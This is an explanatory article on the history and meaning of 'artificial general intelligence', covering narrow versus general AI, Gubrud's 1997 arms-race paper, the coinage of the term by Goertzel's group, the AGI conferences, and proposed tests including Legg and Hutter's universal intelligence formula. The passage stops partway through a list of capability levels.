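# Artificial general intelligence: the term, its role in safety debates, and how policymakers treated it around 2015

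## What does artificial general intelligence mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, from learning and planning to conversation, though definitions differ in detail. The idea is as old as artificial intelligence (AI), the field that tries to make computers do things that seem to require intelligence. For decades it interested mainly researchers and science-fiction writers. Public argument about it picked up in 2014 and 2015, largely over whether such a machine would be dangerous. Most early government documents on the subject date from 2016 and early 2017.

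Officials in the United States and Britain usually wrote "General AI". The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the US National Science and Technology Council, defined it as a "notional future AI system" that behaves at least as intelligently as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". The report contrasted it with Narrow AI, meaning systems for specific applications such as playing strategic games, translating, driving a car or recognising images.

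### Narrow and general AI

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo is a good example of a narrow system. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. The board game had long been difficult for computers because the number of possible continuations is enormous and it is hard to tell from a position who is ahead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo handles both problems with neural networks, which are programs of many simple connected units whose settings come from training instead of hand-written rules. A policy network picks out moves worth considering, a value network estimates the chances of winning from a given position, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. The networks learned first from human experts' games and then from games the program played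 against itself. Before the match with Lee, AlphaGo had won 99.8 per cent of its games against other Go programs and all five against the European champion.

AlphaGo could only play Go. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* points out that it could not play chess or Jeopardy even at a basic level. The IBM machines that had beaten the human champions at those games could not play Go. A person can learn Go, run a shop and write a letter, but AlphaGo only took in board positions and put out moves, so there was no way even to give it the other two tasks.

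Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a critique from cognitive science, found AlphaGo narrow even within Go. People also play the game on boards of other sizes, on a torus or a Möbius strip, on boards with holes, or under the rules of First Capture Go, where the first player to capture a stone wins. A skilled human can adapt to such variants without starting again, but AlphaGo would have needed significant reprogramming and retraining for many of them. Lake and colleagues attributed this to people representing Go as a contest with a goal and a set of rules, which lets them adjust their strategy when a rule changes. They also noted that AlphaGo began with 28.4 million positions from 160,000 expert games and went on to learn from 100 million or more games in all, while Lee Sedol has probably played about 50,000 in his life.

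A general method is different from a general system, though the two are easy to confuse. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which beat other top programs at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). According to *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a study of how fairly such matches compare humans with machines, AlphaZero had a similar architecture to its predecessors but different input representations and training. The method had become more general, but it still produced players of board games, and people had to supply the rules of each game. Vanian (2016) reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Still A Work In Progress* that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had made a related point about AlphaGo at a conference in May 2016. He said that humans had built its networks and chosen its data, and that machine learning was "still 99% human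 work". If he was right, much of the flexibility that AI systems showed that year came from their engineers.

Superhuman skill at one task is poor evidence of breadth, and there is some reason to expect the best system at a task to be a narrow one. Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, published the week of Lee's defeat, argued that a specialised device will outdo a general one at any well-defined job because it has no capacities irrelevant to that job. Computers have stored 13 trillion digits of pi, while the human record for memorising them is 70,000. Some enthusiasts read the Go result differently. Langford, in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, cited a claim on the technology site Slashdot that "true AI" would need no further big breakthroughs, and replied that this was "nowhere close" to the truth.

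A general intelligence can still have limits. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term, concedes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, and that generality comes in degrees. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field with revisions up to February 2026, Wang (2007) repeats a definition he and Goertzel worked out together, that an AGI need not be able to solve every problem but has the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". This definition depends on the capacity to learn, so a newborn child would arguably satisfy it, but a machine with a thousand built-in skills and no way to acquire another would not.

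### Human-level AI, superintelligence, strong AI and consciousness

Writers in these debates often use several related terms interchangeably. Human-level AI is the closest to AGI. Under the American definition of General AI the two are practically the same, but "human-level" describes how well a machine performs, while "general" describes the range of tasks it can handle. A machine that could learn any job, but only slowly and badly, would be general in Wang and Goertzel's sense and still fall short of the human level. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects that tying AGI to human performance is intuitive but anthropocentric and hard to quantify. Bennett instead proposes a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, a definition that still compares machines with humans.

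Superintelligence lies further up the same scale. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people "in practically every field", from social skills to wisdom and creative work in science. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as real-time conversation. Bostrom's 2014 book, as quoted by the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, similarly requires the intellect to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". AlphaGo falls far short of this because it is superhuman in only one domain.

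A superintelligence would therefore also be an AGI, except that the word "practically" allows for a few fields in which it falls short. An AGI need not be a superintelligence, since it could match people at everything but greatly exceed them in only a few fields. The first AGI would probably have uneven abilities, because it would have to reach the human level even at its weakest task, and computers passed that level in arithmetic and chess long ago. Some researchers expect AGI to turn into superintelligence quickly by improving its own design (the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion), a prediction that neither definition confirms or rules out.

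"Strong AI" is more confusing because it has two senses. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI. The older sense, from the philosopher Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), concerns minds rather than abilities: it is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle's weak AI is the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, so it does not mean the same thing as Narrow AI.

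Searle attacked the strong thesis with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. He receives three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and the rules a program. The man gets so good at following the rules that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

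Searle first took up the reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule books and scratch paper, does understand Chinese. He answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The man would then contain the entire system and would understand no more Chinese than before. Defenders of the reply could say that the man's head now holds two sets of processes, only one of which understands Chinese. Searle thought this begged the question, because the only reason to believe that one set understands Chinese is that the answers are correct, and the dispute was about whether correct answers are enough.

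Searle assumes from the start that the machine performs perfectly. If his argument is sound, a computer could do everything a person can do without understanding any of it, and it would still be an AGI by the American definition. Strong AI in Searle's sense does not imply AGI either. His main target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. Proponents of strong AI held that this very narrow program literally understood the stories.

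Consciousness, in the sense of having experiences at all, is also a separate matter. Bostrom expressly left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, and *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* refers only to "apparently intelligent behavior". These definitions therefore do not require an AGI to be conscious. Being conscious is not enough to qualify either, since many animals presumably have experiences but cannot do tasks such as bookkeeping. Some tasks may prove impossible for a machine that isn't conscious, but someone would have to discover this, as it does not follow from the meaning of the terms.

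### The founders' aim and the turn to specific tasks

The field's founders wanted generality from the beginning. Alan Turing suspected in 1950 that it would be easier to build a child-machine and educate it than to capture an adult mind directly. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1955) and three colleagues proposed that ten people study the subject for two months the following summer. They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these that summer. Soon afterwards, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, a program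 they meant both as AI and as a model of how people think.

Progress was much slower than the founders expected. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Early forecasts about automatic translation were also too optimistic. According to Wang, mainstream AI gradually gave up on general-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s and moved to special-purpose solutions to domain-specific problems, partly because the original problem had proved so hard.

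Opinions differ on whether this was a retreat. Wang thinks it left AI with an identity crisis, as a collection of loosely related subfields with no common foundation. The National Science and Technology Council associated the same kind of specialisation with success, and dated the field's acceleration to the late 1990s, when researchers focused more on sub-problems and on practical uses such as medical diagnosis. The two accounts are compatible, because specialisation produced systems that worked, but according to the council, decades of attempts to broaden such systems into General AI had made little progress.

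By the early 2000s, "AI" could refer to work as narrow as a program for spotting fraudulent log-ins, so researchers who still pursued the founders' aim needed another word for it. "Strong AI" already had a philosophical meaning, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a poor description of a program that played chess as well as Deep Blue. Wang writes that many of the people who adopted "AGI" saw it as a new name for what "AI" originally meant. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise described a research community focused on the "original ambitious goals of the AI field".

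### AI around 2015

That community was small and outside the mainstream. The excitement of the time came from deep learning, the training of neural networks with multiple layers. Neural networks were an old idea, but from about 2010 large datasets, better algorithms and faster computers made them work far better. On ImageNet, a standard test in which programs label photographs, the best error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, compared with about 5 per cent for people. In speech recognition, neural networks replaced, component by component, a statistical method that had led since the late 1980s. In 2015 a single learning algorithm from DeepMind reached or passed human level on many simple video games, using only the pixels on the screen and the score.

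No system worked across these domains, and each had odd failings within its own. An image labeller could confidently label what looked to a person like random noise as a particular object. Programs that wrote captions for photographs often named the main objects correctly but got the causal relations between them wrong. Lake and colleagues argued that someone who plays the video game Frostbite well could switch to a new goal in the same game with little or no further practice, because a person has a model of how the game works and can plan with it. The video-game algorithm had no such model and learned only which actions had raised the score under one way of scoring. Language was further behind still. Lake and colleagues wrote that neural networks were widely recognised to be "far from implementing human language abilities".

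Lake and his colleagues thought that human-like learning would need ingredients that deep learning mostly lacked, including causal models of the world, an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, and the ability to build new concepts by recombining old ones. Some of their peers hoped that much larger datasets, richer tasks and far more computing power would be enough. Lake and his colleagues sympathised with that hope and thought it worth exploring, but were "not sure it is a realistic one".

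Much of what followed came from pursuing it. Bennett nicknames the recent period "The Embiggening" because developers kept enlarging their models. One of them, GPT-3, had 175 billion adjustable parameters and learned from 45 terabytes of text. In late 2026 a single large language model can converse, translate, write working software, describe a photograph and work through a mathematical proof.

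## Who coined the term, and how did it spread?

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on nanotechnology and war by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland's physics department. He prepared it for a conference of the Foresight Institute, which promotes molecular nanotechnology, but the phrase did not catch on. The term spread after a group of AI researchers looking for a book title came up with it about five years later, apparently without knowing of Gubrud's paper.

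### Gubrud's warning about an arms race

Gubrud was responding to American military planners, who in Pentagon documents from 1996 and 1997 anticipated lasting technological superiority but warned that a "global peer competitor" might appear between 2005 and 2025. He thought the planners had drawn the wrong lesson from the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States had fought a country that had no allies and whose equipment was a generation behind. He asked what would happen if two roughly equal powers acquired technologies far beyond anything in the plans.

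One of these was the assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds objects molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. Arms production normally grows only as fast as a country can build factories and train workers, but a stock of assemblers would grow by doubling. Gubrud supposed that a mature system might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes, and that a country could turn its available raw material into finished weapons in about a day. Each missed round of copying would roughly double a rival's advantage, so a country that started an hour late would be behind by about sixteen to one. No government could therefore safely wait to see what a rival was doing.

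Gubrud explained the danger using two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if pulling ahead brings a significant advantage, and a crisis is unstable if striking first does. The nuclear standoff had become stable, partly because missile submarines could hide in the ocean and survive a first strike. Assemblers would end that stability by filling the sea with tiny sensors and weapons. The opposing forces would be so close that one side could attack everywhere at once, before the other's units had time to warn each other. Deep shelters and swarms of interceptors might also lead a government to believe it could win a nuclear war.

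Gubrud argued that artificial intelligence could also lead to the same result, because people, not materials, limit arms production and military operations. Even people who believe the enemy is evil get tired, make mistakes, go home to rest and resist "being herded into senseless wars". If machines could replace them in every role, a government could order its whole war machine into action "without delay or resistance". A fully automated production system could also, in principle, produce more of itself, so the doubling argument might still apply even if assemblers proved impossible.

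Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. They also had to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples included running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to imitate the brain or be conscious. His definition is close to the White House's 2016 definition but more practical, because its main test is whether a machine can take over people's work in an economy or an army.

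It also helps explain why the phrase first appeared in a warning about an arms race. Computers already did many jobs that had once needed people, but humans would set the pace as long as any stage of production or command needed a human. Gubrud's argument therefore required what he called "a general replacement for the human brain", and "general" distinguished it from the software of the time. He doesn't seem to have been trying to name a field. He did not comment on the phrase, and elsewhere in the paper he wrote "advanced artificial intelligence" or "human-equivalent AI" for much the same thing.

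The argument is weaker for AI alone than for assemblers. Gubrud acknowledged that automated factories using ordinary bulk processes would probably copy themselves much more slowly. If a round of copying took a year instead of fifteen minutes, a government that noticed a rival's build-up would have months to match it or negotiate. He thought the worst case might be both technologies arriving together, since AI would speed up the design of nanosystems and assemblers would produce enormous numbers of processors. He proposed political remedies, including a ban on weapons in orbit, voluntary inspections, continued nuclear disarmament and eventually a shared system of international security. He knew of the argument that intelligent machines would escape human control, but he was more frightened of a technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself".

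### The search for a book title

Goertzel had run a company called Webmind in New York in the late 1990s, where both Wang and Shane Legg, a young AI researcher, had worked for him. In 2001 or 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, another Webmind colleague, began collecting papers for a book about machines that could think at least as broadly as people. Their working title was *Real AI*. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, a blog post of August 2011, Goertzel recalled that he had thought this title too controversial and had emailed friends to ask for something better. He gave a different reason for wanting a new title in AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI*. At the time he was also using machine learning to analyse genomic data and the sentiment of chat messages, and he felt that this was another kind of real AI.

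The group considered "broad AI", "wide AI" and "general AI". Wang wanted "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order, but the others thought Americans would read the initials as "gay". According to the blog post, Legg came up with "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but soon decided it was better than the other suggestions.

The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but Searle had used that term in a philosophical sense, and its opposite, "weak AI", was unflattering. Ray Kurzweil avoided the second problem by contrasting strong AI with narrow AI, but Goertzel found this odd because "strong" and "narrow" are not opposites.

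The new phrase also had a link to psychology, where researchers had long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor behind these results *g*, or general intelligence, and measure it with IQ tests. "General intelligence" was therefore already an established term, and the group only had to add "artificial." Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur who took part in the discussion, told the interviewer Seth Earley that "general" referred both to breadth and to *g*.

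The comparison with *g* is loose, because psychologists infer *g* from how scores vary together across many people, while AGI concerns the range of things one system can do. A machine could score very well on an IQ test and be unable to do anything else.

Goertzel has since criticized all three words. "Artificial" suggests a tool, but he wanted to build agents, and he prefers "synthetic intelligence", which the AI researcher Joscha Bach uses. He considers "general" an exaggeration, because the only truly general intelligence theorists have described, Marcus Hutter's mathematical construction AIXI, would need infinite computing power. "Intelligence" has no agreed definition. Still, he told the AI Podcast that everyone knows what AI is, and that people with a technical background seem to understand "AGI" immediately.

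The participants' accounts of who proposed the phrase differ slightly. In 2011 Goertzel credited Legg alone. On the podcast he said it was either Legg or Voss, and that perhaps both believed they had invented it. Voss told Intel's podcast that he, Goertzel and Legg tried out various ideas and chose this one together. Legg seems the most likely originator, because Goertzel, who had asked for the suggestions, named him without hesitation in the earlier account. But Goertzel gave that account about nine years after the event, and the emails are private. Both versions could be true, since one person may have suggested a title that all three then chose.

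Documents from 2002 are more reliable on the timing. *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System* (Goertzel, 2002), a list of questions for comparing designs, already used both the phrase and its abbreviation on 20 May. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), written for the forthcoming book, gave its title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. The phrase therefore seems to have been in the subtitle before it replaced *Real AI*, a step missing from Goertzel's recollections.

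Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. In the blog post he wrote that someone had told him about it, and that he and Gubrud first met at the Second AGI Conference in 2010. On the podcast he remembered Gubrud telling him about it himself. AGI-09's call for papers, *The Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2008), gives the conference dates as 6–9 March 2009 and the location as Arlington, Virginia. Goertzel probably had the right conference and the wrong year, since he told the story to illustrate how little people around Washington talk to each other, and Arlington is just across the river from the city.

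There is no evidence that anyone in Goertzel's group had read Gubrud's paper before 2002. It was online, and Goertzel knew some of the group through futurist circles where people also discussed nanotechnology, so one of them could have seen the phrase and forgotten where. But the three words are ordinary enough that the group could easily have chosen them independently. Goertzel called the term obvious in hindsight, and joked that he was waiting for some Russian to say they had published it in 1953.

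### The book, the conferences and the journal

The book's contributors wrote most of the material in 2002 and 2003, but Springer did not publish the hardcover until 30 November 2006, with a 2007 copyright date. This is why some writers date *Artificial General Intelligence* to 2006 and others to 2007. Goertzel's date of 2005, which he gave in both the blog post and the podcast, is wrong.

The term is older than the book. Gubrud used it in 1997, and Goertzel's group was using it by 2002. *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI* (2024), a short history of the idea, makes a more serious error by dating the coinage to 2007. The book's editors may have encouraged this mistake by presenting the book as naming a body of research that had never had a name.

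In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel contrasted the book's projects with narrow AI, such as programs for playing chess, diagnosing illness or proving theorems. They conceded that some of these programs were "extremely successful". Their rough definition of AGI required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", as well as the ability to solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts. Gubrud had not explicitly required self-understanding, since his machines only had to do the work. Some later chapters set out mathematical theories that assumed almost unlimited computing power, and others described practical projects at an early stage.

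The first meeting, a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, drew about 40 researchers on 20 and 21 May 2006, before the book was out. They did not agree on what AGI was or how to build it, but according to Wang they shared the view that intelligence should be studied as a whole. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of the proceedings, Wang and Goertzel (2006) replied to eight common objections, which suggest what the group was hearing from colleagues. Some doubters thought AGI impossible, or denied that general intelligence exists. Others preferred specialised programs because they perform better, or believed that ordinary AI research already covered the subject. Still others called the work premature, fruitless or hype. Only the eighth objection, that AGI would be dangerous, assumed that the research might succeed.

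A full conference followed at the University of Memphis in March 2008, in cooperation with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI researchers. In the call for papers, *CFP*, Klein (2007) welcomed every technical approach, including any "that the conference organizers have never heard of". According to the event's website, *The First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (AGI-08, 2008), the organisers accepted 49 of the 66 papers submitted, and more than 130 people came. That was over three times the attendance at the workshop two years earlier. An acceptance rate of about three quarters is high for computer science, where the leading conferences reject most submissions, so the number of accepted papers is better evidence of interest than of quality.

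The planned session chairs for the second conference included researchers from Google and the University of Michigan, and IBM and AT&T employees sat on the organising committee. The organisers called theirs the only major conference series devoted wholly to building AI with general intelligence at the human level and beyond. The group also started the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. The conference website reported its creation in May 2008, while Wang dates its launch to 2009, perhaps because he is counting from the first issue.

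Much of this activity depended on Goertzel and his associates. He co-edited the book and the workshop proceedings and chaired the 2009 conference, which his company Novamente sponsored. Bruce Klein, who did most to organise the workshop, also worked for Novamente. Even so, the AGI Society, which grew out of these meetings, still has a conference and a journal. Its recent publications include *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which examines whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra qualifies as AGI.

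### How other researchers regarded the term

According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, "artificial general intelligence" became popular among computer scientists who were frustrated by the narrowing of their field. They were a minority, and Wang writes that AGI researchers organised their own conferences and journal because mainstream AI did not widely accept their approach.

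In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel traced this reluctance to the failures that had already turned the field towards narrow problems, including Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, a large government programme of the 1980s. Many researchers were also pleased with the change. Wang and Goertzel quoted a leading textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which praised the field for relying on theorems, experiments and real applications instead of intuition and toy examples. Researchers who shared this view could easily see a conference on general intelligence as a step backwards.

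Wang and Goertzel acknowledged the practical achievements of narrow AI but argued that its pieces were so different that fitting them together into a general system would be hard, perhaps impossible. Most AGI researchers therefore thought they had to design the whole system from the start. The criticism of mainstream AI was reasonable, but AGI researchers did not yet have a working general system of their own, and Wang and Goertzel admitted in the same chapter that the researchers had no consensus on their objective or methods.

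Some of the resistance may have been to the label. Goertzel (2007), speaking early that year, observed that mainstream AI conferences had recently hosted several workshops on "human level intelligence", a term he disliked. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, helped organise a workshop on human-level AI at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. In *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?* he recalled that AGI was controversial at the time. His recollection is useful because most descriptions of the mainstream's attitude come from AGI researchers, who had reason to feel slighted. The AAAI's cooperation with the Memphis conference suggests that the hostility was not universal.

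The public heard little of this. *Stronger* (Craft, 2012), a science-writing thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described AGI research as the work of a small community at a time when Apple's voice assistant Siri and IBM's Jeopardy! program Watson were famous. Craft wrote that none of the well-known systems "begins to approach the all-purpose intelligence of even a human child". *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) describes AGI as a term once confined to technical papers. That is a fair description of these years, although Gubrud's paper was about security policy.

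The term still sounded bold in August 2010, when Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, spoke at a conference in San Francisco. According to a profile reprinted by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, he began to say that he would discuss approaches to building AGI, but stalled before saying "AGI", as if he had just realised what he was about to say. That year he founded DeepMind in London with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.

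Of DeepMind's three founders, only Legg had helped name AGI. After leaving Webmind, he studied for a doctorate under Hutter, who contributed to the book and helped run the 2009 conference. The two worked out a formal measure of machine intelligence. Legg brought the term from a community of perhaps a few hundred people to a company that could hire full-time researchers to pursue AGI. Google bought the company in 2014.

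The community's designs spread less widely than the term. Many of its members favoured "architectures", plans for a complete mind with separate parts for functions such as memory, reasoning and perception. DeepMind became known for deep learning, as did OpenAI, which later adopted AGI as its stated goal. Wang now complains in his online introduction to the field that many people equate AGI with large language models and have never heard of the other approaches.

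## How could anyone tell that a system is AGI?

The field has no accepted test for AGI. The best-known candidate is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, objected that this tests humanness more than intelligence, since a machine would have to fake typing errors and poor arithmetic. In one contest, a judge mistook a human for a machine because the judge thought nobody could know that much about Shakespeare. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, added that language models already pass some versions of the test, and that passing often shows only that people are easy to fool.

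Later definitions mostly ignore whether a machine seems human and ask what it can do. They disagree about what to count.

### Jobs, goals, adaptation and learning

One approach is to test whether a machine can do people's jobs. Gubrud's 1997 description of AGI was based on whether a machine could take a person's place in industry or war. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed a similar "employment test", in which a machine reaches the human level when it can do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. The share of those jobs it can do acceptably measures progress. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work".

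Jobs are a practical test because economists already count them and employers already judge how well people do them. But Morris and colleagues point out that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined price. They also object to any definition that requires a machine to already be doing a job, because laws or customs could keep a capable system out of work. Nilsson's wording avoids this objection because it depends only on what a machine is able to do. But it requires the machine to have a body, since jobs include plumbing and nursing. Most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks.

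Goertzel described intelligence in 2006 as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". By his definition, a general intelligence must do this for many kinds of goal in many contexts, including some its builders did not foresee. This is closer to what people usually mean by "general", but it doesn't specify how much variety is enough. The psychologist Gary Marcus tried to make a similar idea concrete with five tasks, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Morris and colleagues replied that failing some of these tasks might show that a system is not an AGI, but passing all five would not clearly show that it is one.

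Wang defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, a system that has unlimited time or already knows the answer does not need intelligence. Legg and Hutter thought the condition about limits was either unnecessary or wrong. The definition need not mention limits if they are unavoidable, and if someone found a way around them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting, enormously powerful machines were intelligent. They also argued that we would not call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller.

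The disagreement matters most for a machine that looks up every answer in a huge table. Legg and Hutter care only about performance, so they would have to call the machine intelligent if the table were good enough. Wang would not, because the machine never adapts. Bennett sides with Wang and counts the examples a system needs and the energy it uses, which would put today's language models at a disadvantage.

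In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much practice it had. In his view, skill alone is poor evidence of general intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. Chollet's test, ARC, consists of small puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should be of little help.

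A machine can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. A machine that had learned every existing job from billions of examples, but could learn nothing further, would pass Nilsson's test and fail Chollet's. A machine with the mind of a bright but untrained teenager might do the reverse.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, wanted a definition that applied equally to people, animals and programs. They collected informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned this into a formula:

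Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have the following meanings.

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning anything that chooses actions in response to what has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
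- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

The rewards define the goal, much as an experimenter uses food to show a rat what to do. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each additional bit of K(μ), so a 10-bit environment counts half as much as a 9-bit one. Some weighting like this is necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and the total would otherwise have no limit.

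Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, but a complicated polynomial also fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, so the weighting favours agents that reason this way.

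Nobody can compute the measure exactly, mainly because of K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. To be certain of K, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these will still be running after any given amount of time, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will eventually stop. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by generating random programs, testing the agent in the environments they describe and weighting the results by program length. A related test by José Hernández-Orallo, the C-Test, replaces K with a computable measure of complexity. It uses puzzles such as continuing the sequence a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and it gave plausible results when he tried it on people. Unlike environments, however, its puzzles do not react to what the solver does.

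To see how the weights work, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist collects all the reward in the simplest environment and none in the others, while a generalist collects 0.6 of the reward in each.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's contribution | Generalist's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 |
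| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.075 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.03125 × 0.6 = 0.01875 |
| Total | 0.40625 | 0.25 | 0.24375 |

The specialist scores slightly higher because the simplest environment has more weight than the other two combined. The generalist would need about 0.615 in each environment to tie. The formula is a weighted sum of performance with no separate bonus for breadth, so an excellent result in a heavily weighted environment can make up for complete failure elsewhere.

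This seems to conflict with what Legg and Hutter wrote about specialists. They said IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had very low universal intelligence, below even a crude program that records which actions have been rewarded. The difference is that Deep Blue was good only at chess, a fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, while the specialist in the table is good at the simplest environment. A narrow system therefore scores much lower on the measure when its one skill is complex.

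The full sum favors generalists more than three environments suggest. Adding a single 6-bit environment, in which the generalist again scores 0.6 and the specialist scores 0, puts the generalist ahead by 0.253 to 0.25. Because the full sum includes infinitely many environments, an agent that is competent almost everywhere has many more chances to catch up.

A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the computer it is written for. Legg and Hutter's formula assumes a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that can matter a great deal for short programs, though it hardly matters for very long ones. Suppose that on another machine the first environment takes 3 bits and the second takes 2. The specialist's score falls to 0.125 and the generalist's stays at 0.24375, so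 the generalist now wins easily even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect could be severe. They described an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and another brings nothing forever. They then chose the weights so that this environment counted for 99.9 per cent of the total, which means every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move. Using similar constructions, they proved that for any computable strategy, including doing nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. AIXI, the theoretical agent Hutter designed to get the highest possible score, can come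 out near the bottom.

Leike and Hutter considered the machines in their proofs unnatural, and a sensible choice of machine would avoid such absurd results. But no one has found a satisfactory rule for deciding which machines are natural, so the measure is less objective than it first appeared. The measure also has no threshold for AGI. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

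They used a comparison with randomness to defend a definition that no one can fully test. Mathematicians can define a random sequence, but no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Defining AGI as a high score on a fixed set of tests has the same problem.

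### Levels and scores

More recent proposals give up universality and compare machines with people. Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind, who included Legg, reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that a good one should cover both generality and performance, and should describe stages on the way instead of a single finish line. Their framework therefore has two columns, for narrow and general systems, and six levels of performance. Above level 0, which is for things like calculators that are not AI at all, the levels are:

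1. Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
2. Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
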